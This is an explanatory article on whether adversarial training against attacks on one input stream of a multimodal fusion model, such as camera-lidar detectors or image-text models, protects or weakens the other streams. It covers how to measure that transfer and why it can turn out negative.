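# Does adversarial training on one input stream protect a multimodal model against attacks on the others?

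## Fused models, attacks on one input, and adversarial training

Many machine-learning systems take in more than one kind of data. A self-driving car combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A speech recogniser can combine sound with video of the speaker's lips, and a chatbot can take a photograph along with a typed question. Each source of input is a *stream*, and a model that combines two or more streams to produce one output is a *fused model*.

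Fused models, like other neural networks, can be attacked through their inputs. Someone who knows how the model responds can compute a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the output wrong. *Adversarial training*, the standard defence, repeatedly computes such changes against the current version of the model and trains it on the altered inputs. A developer may alter only one of several streams, perhaps because an attack there seems most likely, and then needs to find out how the training affected the model's vulnerability to attacks on the others.

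A car's object detector, for example, takes in a colour image from a front camera and a lidar point cloud, which is the set of 3D positions where laser pulses bounced off something. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian or cyclist) and a confidence score.

### What the second sensor adds, and where it enters

A camera records colour and texture but does not measure depth directly. Lidar measures depth and shape but captures texture poorly, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Measuring how much a detector gains from having both requires a score.

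The usual score for object detection is *average precision* (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it sufficiently overlaps a labelled object of its class. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues require the area the two boxes share to exceed 0.7 of the area they cover together for cars, and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The predicted boxes are then ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects found so far. AP is the average of precision over the range of recall, so a high AP requires finding most objects with few false boxes. The mean of AP over the classes is *mAP*, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Benchmarks differ in their classes and matching rules, so an mAP from one dataset is a poor guide to an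 mAP from another.

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lists a lidar-only version of the detector TransFusion at 65.1 mAP on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and the version that also uses cameras at 67.5. The camera-only detectors with validation scores in the same table reach 34.3 and 37.0. These detectors all draw boxes in three dimensions, where depth matters most. For flat boxes on the image, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher score for a camera-only detector (0.322) than for a lidar-only one (0.238). Which stream a fused model relies on more therefore depends on the task.

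Wang and colleagues also built the two main fusion designs from one base detector, YOLOv4, which makes the difference between them easy to see. For *early fusion*, they project the lidar points onto the image and fill the gaps from the nearest point, which gives a depth map with a value at every pixel. A second map records how far each filled-in value lies from a real lidar point. They add both maps to the red, green and blue channels to make a five-channel image, so the detector mixes data from the two sensors in its first layer. For *late fusion*, the image and the lidar maps pass through separate feature-extraction networks. The detector then joins the two sets of features, and a shared final part, the head, turns them into boxes.

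Sources define the types of fusion quite differently. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish early, mid-level and late fusion, and classify many designs that merge features from separate networks as mid-level. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends mid-level fusion within a single vehicle. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 attack studies, reserve "late fusion" for systems in which each sensor has a complete detector and a rule matches the resulting bounding boxes.

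When a network combines camera and lidar features and is trained end to end, adversarial training against camera attacks also changes the weights that process lidar. If two detectors are trained separately and a hand-written rule merges their bounding boxes, training one cannot change the other's weights, although it can still change the merged output.

### Why redundancy looked like protection

Designers expected two benefits from a second sensor, and Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, separate them neatly. One comes from complementary information. In the notation of information theory,

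$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) \ge I(Y; X_1),$$

which means that two streams together carry at least as much information about the target $Y$ as one of them alone. The other benefit comes from shared information. Camera and lidar both register that something the size of a car stands ahead, so when one fails the other can partly stand in for it.

Cao and colleagues set out to challenge the security version of this idea, which holds that as long as an attacker cannot reach every sensor at once, some fusion algorithm can always use the untouched sensor to detect or prevent the attack. Even if such an algorithm exists, ordinary training is not guaranteed to find it.

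Redundancy does help when a sensor simply breaks down. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), which was trained with sensors randomly switched off, kept 85.2% of its mAP without the cameras and 67.3% without the lidar. But a broken camera sends nothing, whereas an attacker chooses the plausible camera image that most harms the particular model. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fused models fail under such an attack on any one stream. Khan and colleagues add that the procedure for reconciling the sensors also becomes a target.

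### An attack on one stream

Write $x_i$ for stream $i$, $x_{-i}$ for all the other streams, $y$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the model and $\theta$ for its weights. The loss $L$ is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the output is wrong. A *single-stream attack* leaves the weights and the other streams alone and looks for

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i,\; x_{-i};\, \theta),\, y\big).$$

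Here $\delta_i$ is the change to stream $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed. Most work on cameras and lidar measures the size of a change with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Under this norm, the budget limits each number in the input separately, so an attack may change every pixel value at once, each by up to $\epsilon_i$. A *joint attack* maximises over changes to several streams together, each within its own budget.

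Each stream's attack budget is measured in its own units. Wang and colleagues let their training attacks change the image by up to 2 units of colour intensity and move each lidar point by up to 0.3 metres. Yang and colleagues, whose models also take text as input, let the attacker replace one word per sentence. Colour levels, metres and words can't be converted into one another, so any claim that one stream is "more vulnerable" than another depends on the chosen budgets.

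Many attackers can change only part of the input. Wang and colleagues represent this limit with a *mask* $m_i$, which is 1 inside a permitted region and 0 elsewhere. They multiply the perturbation by the mask entry by entry, so the attacked input becomes $x_i + m_i \odot \delta_i$ instead of $x_i + \delta_i$. A mask of all ones lets the attacker alter the entire image or point cloud, which is the usual *digital attack*. Their other mask limits the change to the boxes around cars, to simulate attacks that someone could carry out by altering a real vehicle.

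In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) call an attack *physically realisable* if the attacker can carry it out on real objects, it changes only a small part of the object so as not to look suspicious, and it fools the model. Stickers on a stop sign are one example. Their experiments add the stickers digitally, but *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a physical attack has to work across viewpoints, distances and lighting, and survive printing and sensor noise. An attack confined to a car-box mask is therefore still stronger than most attacks a person could carry out on a street.

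Which streams an attack reaches also depends on its physical medium. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it has little effect on the lidar. Researchers have fooled lidar by firing lasers at it. Cao and colleagues attacked the camera and lidar jointly with a single object, a 3D-printed traffic cone whose surface shape they optimised to change both the image and the point cloud.

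They report an *attack success rate* above 90%. This is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal, here making the detector miss the object. Successful attacks raise this rate and lower mAP, and the rate means little unless the goal is given. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. Cao and colleagues did test their attack on a complete system, in a simulator, and the car hit the cone in all 100 runs.

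The streams, regions, sizes, and the attacker's knowledge of the model together make up the *threat model*. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each input number. Cao and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer it. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks that access. Zhou and colleagues use a black-box setting, attacking the camera or the radar but never both, and find that camera attacks do far more damage. However, the researchers use blurs and lens distortions of preset strength as camera attacks and do not search for the worst case, so their experiment is closer to a test of degraded sensors than to the maximisation above.

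### Finding the worst change

For a neural network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly, and gradients supply an approximation. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It computes, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, and then moves all pixels by the full budget in the harmful direction:

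$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes to the input can shift the output so much. If the input has $n$ entries and the weights have average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes only slightly.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. After each step it recomputes the gradient and, if the accumulated change exceeds the budget, projects that change back to the nearest allowed value. The "descent" is on the negative loss, so the loss itself increases. The one-step method is designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and is not meant to find the best attack. PGD comes closer to finding it. In *Towards Deep Learning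 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This evidence comes from small images and one input stream, and a weak search can always make a model look more robust than it is.

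### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed change for each training example. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the attacked examples.

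Adversarial training differs from adding noise to the data because it searches for a worst case. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, an undefended network got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

Developers often use a single step in the inner loop to save compute. Wang and colleagues train with FGSM from a random starting point and then attack with PGD. Single-step training can work, but *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes how it sometimes collapses, with accuracy under PGD dropping abruptly to 0%. Testing with FGSM alone could miss this collapse.

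Everything now hangs on $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues insist that the developer specify it first, because the guarantee that a low loss provides covers the changes in $\mathcal{S}$ and no others. With one image as input, $\mathcal{S}$ is a budget and perhaps a mask. The car detector has two inputs, and the developer must also say which of them the inner maximisation may alter:

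$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{cam}} = \{(\delta_{\text{cam}}, 0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{lidar}} = \{(0, \delta_{\text{lidar}})\}, \qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{joint}} = \{(\delta_{\text{cam}}, \delta_{\text{lidar}})\},$$

with each $\delta$ inside its own budget. The joint set contains the other two, so a truly low worst-case loss on it would cover single-stream attacks as well. Real training seldom gets the loss that low.

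Suppose the developer picks $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cam}}$. The model's *same-stream robustness* is then its performance under camera attacks. Its *cross-stream transfer* is the change this training causes in performance under lidar attacks. Transfer can be positive, zero or negative, and each was a reasonable guess before anyone ran the experiment.

Protection might carry over because the streams share layers. A head that sees many scenes in which camera and lidar features disagree is trained to resolve such conflicts, and some of that training could help when the lidar is the false one. Mądry and colleagues found that training against PGD protected against a wide range of other attacks, though all of them were on the same image input.

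One reason to expect no effect is that $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cam}}$ contains no changes to the lidar, so the training never directly rewards resistance to them. Protection can fail to transfer between attacks even within a single stream. Wu and colleagues trained face recognisers against small changes spread over the whole image, then attacked them with adversarial patterns inside a pair of glasses. Accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks, although the same models held up much better against the whole-image attacks they had trained on.

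Adversarial training on the camera could also make the lidar easier to attack, if it protects the camera by shifting weight onto the lidar. Kim and Ghosh's linear model shows how. Let the target be $z_1 + z_2 + 4z_3$, with coefficients chosen for illustration, where only stream 1 contains $z_1$, only stream 2 contains $z_2$, and both contain $z_3$. The model can read $z_3$ from either stream, with weights $g_1$ and $g_2$, and any non-negative pair that adds up to 4 predicts perfectly on clean data. An attacker who can change each entry of a stream by up to $\epsilon$ can move the output by up to $(1+g_1)\epsilon$ through stream 1, or $(1+g_2)\epsilon$ through stream 2. An even split gives $3\epsilon$ for both. Training against attacks on stream 1 alone favours $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 4$, which lowers the maximum change to $\epsilon$ for stream 1 but raises it to $5\epsilon$ for stream 2. Predictions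 on clean data stay perfect, so a test without attacks would not reveal the change. Real detectors are not linear and have other ways to adapt, so the example establishes only that the effect can happen, but Wang and colleagues report that it often happens in camera-lidar detectors.

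## How to measure whether protection carries over

Measuring cross-stream transfer requires comparing an adversarially trained model with the same model trained without attacks. If a detector trained against camera attacks scores 38 under lidar attacks, the training may have helped, hurt or done nothing, depending on what the detector would have scored under the same lidar attacks without that training.

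### The training-by-attack table

The evaluator starts with an undefended model trained on clean data, then trains one more model for each training regime of interest, such as attacks on stream A, attacks on stream B, and joint attacks. The evaluator tests every model with no attack and with a single-stream attack on each stream in turn. The scores go in a *training-by-attack table*, with one row per training regime and one column per attacked stream.

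In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built an early table of this kind for a single stream. They trained image classifiers against five types of image change, such as elastic distortion, and tested them with 32 attacks, covering six or seven sizes of each type. Wang and colleagues applied the same design to two streams. They trained detectors against image attacks and tested them with lidar attacks, then did the reverse, and called the effect on the other sensor a "cross-channel externality".

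Write $P(r, s)$ for the performance of the model from training regime $r$ under an attack on stream $s$, and $\varnothing$ for the undefended regime. Transfer from A to B is then

$$T_{A \to B} = P(A, B) - P(\varnothing, B).$$

This assumes a score where higher is better, such as accuracy or mAP. With an attack success rate the sign flips.

The subtraction isolates the effect of adversarial training only if the two models are otherwise alike, which can be hard to arrange. Wang and colleagues trained their clean detectors for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and gave adversarial training 25 epochs on a different learning-rate schedule, so part of any gap could come from the schedule. They also tried a longer, conventional schedule for adversarial training and saw no improvement in robustness, which makes that explanation less likely. A cleaner control would be an undefended model trained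 for the same extra epochs on clean data.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They are accuracies in percent for a model with two streams.

| Model | Clean | Attack on A | Attack on B | Weakest stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Trained against attacks on A | 72 | 60 | 38 | 38 |

The training worked on stream A, where accuracy under attack rose by 20 points. Accuracy under attacks on stream B fell from 50 to 38, so transfer from A to B is −12 points.

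Those 12 points have two components. The hardened model is worse even without an attack, because its clean accuracy fell by 8. It is also more sensitive to the attack on B, which used to cost 30 points (80 to 50) and now costs 34 (72 to 38). Write $D(r, s)$ for the drop from clean performance to performance under attack. The split is

$$T_{A \to B} = \big[P(A, \text{clean}) - P(\varnothing, \text{clean})\big] - \big[D(A, B) - D(\varnothing, B)\big] = -8 - 4 = -12.$$

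Separating the two losses matters because they need different remedies. Milder training might recover lost clean accuracy, while added sensitivity suggests that the model now relies more on stream B.

This split is only an accounting convention, though, and another convention gives a different answer. The attack on B removed 37.5% of the undefended model's clean accuracy. If it had removed the same share of the hardened model's clean accuracy, that model would have scored 45. By this calculation, lost clean accuracy explains 5 of the 12 points and added sensitivity explains 7. Readers can do either calculation if a paper reports clean accuracy.

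The last column of the table is the *weakest-stream score*, the lowest performance under any single-stream attack. It fell from 40 to 38. An attacker who can choose which stream to attack would have picked A before the training and would pick B after it, with slightly more success. The 20-point gain on A doesn't help against that attacker, but it does help if the attacker can reach only A, so the threat model has to be defined first. The score also leaves out joint attacks, which need a separate column.

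Kim and Ghosh introduced a score of this kind for detectors. Their *minAP* is the lowest average precision over tests that each corrupt a single source:

$$\text{minAP} = \min_i \text{AP}_i, \qquad \text{maxDiffAP} = \max_{i,j} |\text{AP}_i - \text{AP}_j|,$$

where $\text{AP}_i$ is the average precision with source $i$ corrupted. *maxDiffAP* is the largest gap between any two of those scores, so a low value means that the model is about equally robust to trouble in each source. They tested a camera-lidar car detector with random noise on one sensor at a time. On the easiest objects it had a minAP of 47.4 and a maxDiffAP of 26.7, so its better score was about 74. Training with noise on each sensor separately raised minAP to 71.7 and cut the gap to 3.7. Nearly all the gain came on the sensor that had been the weak one.

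Random noise is a much gentler test than an attack, but both definitions apply to attacks without change. In the invented example, the lowest score falls only from 40 to 38, while the gap between streams grows from 10 to 22. The gap is of little use on its own, because a model that fails completely under every attack has a gap of zero.

### Other things called "transfer"

Papers on adversarial robustness use "transfer" for at least two other effects, neither of which shows whether training on one stream protects another.

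In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) reused image encoders that other researchers had already hardened. An image encoder is the network that turns a picture into features for the language model. They built these encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and they describe robustness as transferring from the encoder to the full model. But the attacks in training and in testing both changed the image, so the results are evidence of same-stream robustness and belong in the table's column for the stream that the training attacked.

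Attacks can also transfer between models. An attacker computes a harmful input on one model and uses it against another, whose weights may be secret. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews several image-text attacks that aim to improve this kind of transfer. This transfer is a property of the attack and doesn't have to involve a defence.

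A direct test of cross-stream transfer requires attacking stream B on two models, one undefended and one trained against attacks on stream A. Anything less gives only indirect evidence; for example, attacking each stream of an undefended model fills one row of the table. Those results can show which stream is weak, but not how training would change that.

### Was there any protection to carry over?

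If training on A leaves performance under B-attacks unchanged, the A-attack results need to be checked before concluding that protection failed to spread. If performance under A-attacks did not rise either, the training produced no protection, and we can't tell from this result whether protection spreads.

Adversarial training sometimes fails to protect even the input stream it was applied to. Malik and colleagues adversarially trained a LLaVA model whose image encoder was the standard, unhardened CLIP, using image attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. On clean images, average captioning quality fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on CIDEr, a score based on overlap with captions that people wrote, and accuracy on questions about images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under their strongest image attack, both scores were zero after training and had been at or near zero before it, so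 the training gave no protection against that attack. They blame the fragile features of the standard encoder, since the same procedure did help when they started from a hardened one. Wang and colleagues also found cases in which training on a sensor left the detector less robust to attacks on the same sensor.

A fall in the B column is still a harm when the A column shows no gain, but it should count as damage from failed training rather than a side effect of protecting A.

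### Streams that the model ignores

A model that ignores its audio track will score the same whatever an attacker does to the sound, so its audio results will look excellent even though it has learned no defence. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in robot-control models that seemed robust to reworded instructions but largely ignored the instructions altogether.

Adversarial training can also cause this problem in a model that didn't already have it. In the linear model from the previous section, performance under attacks on stream 1 improved because the model used stream 1 less. The gain of 20 on stream A in the worked example could have the same cause.

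The evaluator can detect this by replacing the content of one stream with something plainly different and checking whether the output changes. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) distinguishes deletion tests, which blank out a stream, from contradiction tests, which replace it with misleading content, such as a caption from another picture.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests ten models that take video, audio and text. In each clean example, all three streams depict the same thing, such as a barking dog, and the model answers a factual question about it. The benchmark then replaces one stream with content about something else. People could identify the subject from any single stream about 93 to 95% of the time, so no stream was much more informative than another. Yet swapping the text lowered accuracy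 by 19.5 points on average, swapping the video lowered it by 6.1, and swapping the audio made almost no difference. If an audio attack on one of these models failed, an obvious explanation would be that the model makes little use of audio.

Al Nazi and colleagues also divide each drop by the model's clean accuracy, which makes models of different quality easier to compare. Their *normalised reliance* on stream $m$ is

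$$\Delta_m^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{m\ \text{swapped}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If two streams carry the same information, this measure can make the model appear to rely on neither, because swapping one may have little effect while the model can still use the other. Al Nazi and colleagues therefore also compute Shapley values, which average a stream's contribution over every combination of the other streams being intact or swapped.

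Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. *Quantifying Modality Contributions* links the use of accuracy to inconsistent findings across studies. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) uses a finer measure. It suppresses one channel at a time and records how far the model's whole probability distribution over outputs moves, plus any increase in the loss on the correct answer. It then scales the results into a vector of reliance on each channel and compares the vectors of an older model and its successor. The same comparison would work for a model before and after adversarial training. If reliance on A has collapsed, the gain under A-attacks comes partly from the model using A less.

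A model can disregard the ordinary content of a stream and still respond to a perturbation that an attacker has optimised, so a swap that has no effect does not show that an attack would fail. If neither swaps nor attacks on a stream have any effect, the model is probably ignoring the stream.

Training choices can also make a model less likely to neglect one of its inputs. Wang and colleagues trained their Waymo detectors from scratch because they worried that weights pretrained on image datasets would bias the models towards the camera and leave the lidar unused.

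### Budgets in different units

Perturbation budgets for camera and lidar have no common unit, and Kim and Ghosh acknowledge that it is hard to set even equal levels of random noise for the two sensors.

Measuring transfer from A to B doesn't require a common unit for attack budgets, because both scores in the subtraction come from the same attack on B with the same budget. Units do matter for claims that compare columns, such as "lidar is the weaker stream", and therefore for the weakest-stream score, minAP and maxDiffAP. For example, halving the lidar budget may make the camera the weakest stream. Those scores can be interpreted only alongside the budgets, which should be based on what a plausible attacker could do to each sensor.

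Even within one column, testing at a single attack budget can give a misleading result. With a tiny budget, the attack barely works on either model, and transfer is little more than the difference in clean accuracy. With a huge budget, both models score near zero, so transfer is also near zero. Between those extremes, the models' performance curves can cross, making transfer positive at some budgets and negative at others. The evaluator should therefore plot performance against budget for both models.

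Kang and colleagues offer two rules for choosing the range of attack budgets. A model trained at the smallest budget should be about as accurate on clean data as an ordinary model. Attacks at the largest budget should either cut accuracy substantially even after adversarial training or distort the images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from their own results, two of the five attack types looked stronger than they were.

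They also drew only conclusions that would hold under any rescaling of the budgets. For example, training against large elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against those distortions and lowered it against every other type of attack, which is true whatever units the budgets use. Similarly, if training on A lowers performance at every B budget in a sensible range, transfer from A to B is negative regardless of how colour levels compare with metres.

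Some researchers try to put the streams on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues perturb the features that each stream produces inside the model and set each budget to a fraction $\lambda$ of the size of those features:

$$\epsilon_m = \lambda \, \|x_m\|_F,$$

where $x_m$ holds the features of stream $m$ and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. They attacked one stream at a time in a model that judges sentiment and humour from video, sound and text, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5, and the streams differed clearly in how fast performance fell.

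This makes the columns comparable in one mathematical sense, but real attackers change pixels and words and cannot edit features directly. A 10% change to the text features may not correspond to any sentence. If training alters the encoders that produce the features, the same $\lambda$ can also allow a different absolute change in the hardened model than in the undefended one, so subtracting one model's result from the other's no longer cancels the effect of the budget.

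### Attacks that are too weak

A weak attack inflates any score in the table, but the measure of transfer is distorted when an attack is weak in one row and strong in the other. If the attack on B happens to fail against the hardened model, transfer will look positive even if the training gave B no protection.

Malik and colleagues give a good idea of the size of the error by comparing two image attacks with the same budget of 8/255. The weaker was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run against one correct caption per image. The stronger used several correct captions, set aside the images on which it had already succeeded, and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. A LLaVA model with FARE, a hardened image encoder, had an average captioning score of 39.0 under the weaker attack and 13.0 under the stronger one. With the unhardened encoder, the scores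 were 5.1 and 1.1. The stronger attack therefore reduced the measured benefit of the hardened encoder from about 34 points to about 12.

Evaluators must also compute new attacks for each model. If they reuse B-attacks computed on the undefended model, they are testing whether attacks transfer between models. The hardened model will tend to look more robust than it is, because nobody searched for its own weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that the attacker should know the defence, adapt to it, and have no artificial limit on computing power. Such adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which also predicts fewer independent evaluations of large language models because attacking them is so expensive.

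Several precautions help:

- Use more attack steps in testing than in training. Kang and colleagues took 10 steps in training and 50 in testing for most attacks, and 30 and 100 for elastic distortion, which is harder to optimise.
- Run more than one attack algorithm. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), which attacks the text and the figures of scientific papers separately to mislead AI reviewers, calls a single algorithm insufficient and uses three on the figures.
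- Choose a well-tested implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a protocol and public leaderboard that compare implementations by how close they come to a model's true worst case.
- Keep the replayed attacks as a cross-check. If attacks saved from another model do more damage than freshly computed ones, the fresh search is failing.

The last precaution can expose *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients stop pointing towards harmful changes that still exist. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model seems robust. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that gradient masking can also undermine the training itself. They trained digit classifiers against three types of change but reached only 50% accuracy under attack, which they attribute partly to gradient masking.

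In an image-text model, results for text attacks are less trustworthy than results for image attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that gradients guide an attacker well through pixel values but poorly through words, because words are discrete, and that people still find more damaging inputs by hand than automated searches do. Attacks on language models also seldom have an agreed budget. If adversarial training on images appears to give no protection against text attacks, the text attack may have been too weak to show a difference between the model with that training and the one without.

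### Small test sets

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often test them on few examples. Malik and colleagues used 500 images per dataset, and Wang and colleagues used 202 frames from one driving dataset and 118 from another.

Suppose each score behind the earlier invented transfer of −12 came from 200 examples marked right or wrong. If each model were tested on a different 200 examples, a 95% interval would run from about −22 to −2, which barely excludes zero. Attacking the same 200 examples on both models usually gives a narrower interval, because examples on which the models agree cancel out. If only the undefended model was right under attack on 30 examples, and only the hardened one on 6, the interval would run from about −18 to −6.

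*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports results in this paired form for robot-control models on 1,506 shared tasks. When the camera view changed, one new model succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on 9 that the new model failed. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. For a second pair of models, the counts were 31 and 28, which is about the even split expected by chance.

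Average precision needs a slightly different method because it pools boxes from all frames and has no right-or-wrong mark for each frame. The evaluator can draw many random samples of frames, with replacement, and recompute the transfer on each sample.

Published error bars may cover less than they seem to. Kim and Ghosh give 95% intervals, such as 47.41 ± 0.28 for minAP, from five evaluations with fresh random noise. These intervals reflect variation from the noise, but not from the choice of test frames or between training runs. Two runs of the same adversarial training can produce different models, so a gain or loss of a few points is weak evidence of transfer when each row comes from a single run.

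## Why hardening one stream can weaken or protect another

Whether adversarial training on one stream weakens or protects another depends largely on what the training can change. If the model can learn to rely less on the attacked stream and more on another, that other stream tends to become easier to attack. Training that has to improve something both streams use can protect both.

### Moving weight onto the other stream

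The clearest negative case is Kim and Ghosh's linear model, described earlier for the target $z_1 + z_2 + 4z_3$. With general coefficients, the target is

$$y = b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + b_3 z_3,$$

and any split of the weight on the shared signal $z_3$ with $g_1 + g_2 = b_3$ is exact on clean data. Kim and Ghosh used the model to show that ordinary training need not make a fused model robust to noise on a single source. They did not consider training on just one stream, so the transfer figures below are a derivation from their model, not results that they report.

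Suppose independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ hits every entry of one stream. Noise on stream 1 reaches the output through the weights $b_1$ and $g_1$, so the expected squared errors for the two streams are

$$E_1 = \sigma^2 (b_1^2 + g_1^2), \qquad E_2 = \sigma^2 (b_2^2 + g_2^2).$$

Let $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, $b_3 = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$. An even split of the shared weight gives $E_1 = E_2 = 5$. Training with noise on stream 1 alone lowers $E_1$ but does not penalize $E_2$, so the shared weight moves to stream 2, as before, giving $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 4$.

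A worst-case change of up to $\epsilon$ per entry causes an absolute error of $\epsilon(|b_1| + |g_1|)$ for stream 1 and $\epsilon(|b_2| + |g_2|)$ for stream 2. With $\epsilon = 1$, the costs are:

| Disturbance | Even split (2 and 2) | After training on stream 1 (0 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on stream 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Random noise on stream 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Worst-case change to stream 1 | 3 | 1 |
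| Worst-case change to stream 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Worst-case change to both | 6 | 6 |

The damage from the two single-stream attacks totals 6 under either split, so stream 2 loses exactly as much robustness as stream 1 gains. With random noise, stream 2 loses more than stream 1 gains, because the errors are squared.

In their appendix, Kim and Ghosh derive the same quantity for a classifier instead of a regression. In the worst case, an attack on stream 1 lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on that stream.

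Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show more generally that adversarial training of a linear model acts as a penalty on its weights. The inner maximisation has an exact solution, and the loss on each example becomes

$$\big(|y - x^\top \beta| + \epsilon \|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an $\ell_2$ attack, whose budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the attack may alter only stream 1, the penalty covers only the weights on stream 1, and weight on stream 2 costs nothing.

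The private signal $z_1$ has no substitute in stream 2, so dropping it lowers clean accuracy. For example, if $z_1$ is always $+a$ or $-a$, training keeps its full weight when $\epsilon < a$ and sets the weight to zero when $\epsilon > a$. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that when the attack covers the whole input, a large enough budget drives every weight to zero.

Real sensors limit the shift toward stream 2 because each measures the shared information imperfectly, and averaging two readings reduces the error. Suppose each stream's copy of $z_3$ has its own noise of variance 1, and training adds noise of variance 1 to stream 1. If the two weights must still add up to 4, the best split is $g_1 = 4/3$ and $g_2 = 8/3$. The added noise then raises the error by about 2.8 on stream 1 and 8.1 on stream 2. The increase on stream 2 is still negative transfer, but it is much smaller than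 the 17 in the table. The clean error from the sensors' own noise rises only from 8 to 8.9, so a test without attacks would barely show the change.

Transfer also depends on how the weight is initially split between the streams. If the model already reads $z_3$ only from stream 2, or if the streams share nothing, there is no weight for training on stream 1 to move, so transfer is zero. Transfer can be positive if the weights start with opposite signs. For example, if $g_1 = -1$ and $g_2 = 5$, training on stream 1 moves $g_1$ up to 0 and $g_2$ down to 4, which lowers the worst-case error on stream 2 from 6 to 5.

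Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution splits the shared weight evenly. Networks trained step by step may not start with that even split. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) calculates how long such a network relies on a single stream early in training, which depends on the layer where it fuses the streams.

### Why attacking both streams need not balance them

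A joint attack causes an error of 6 under both splits in the table, so training against it doesn't favor the even one. Kim and Ghosh are more optimistic, writing that if the private signals are reasonably balanced, ordinary adversarial training on all sources at once can defend against single-source attacks just as well as training on the worst single source. But their proof shows only that every division of the shared weight, from all on stream 1 to all on stream 2, gives the same joint loss. These divisions include the even split, but also the one that leaves stream 2 with an error of 5.

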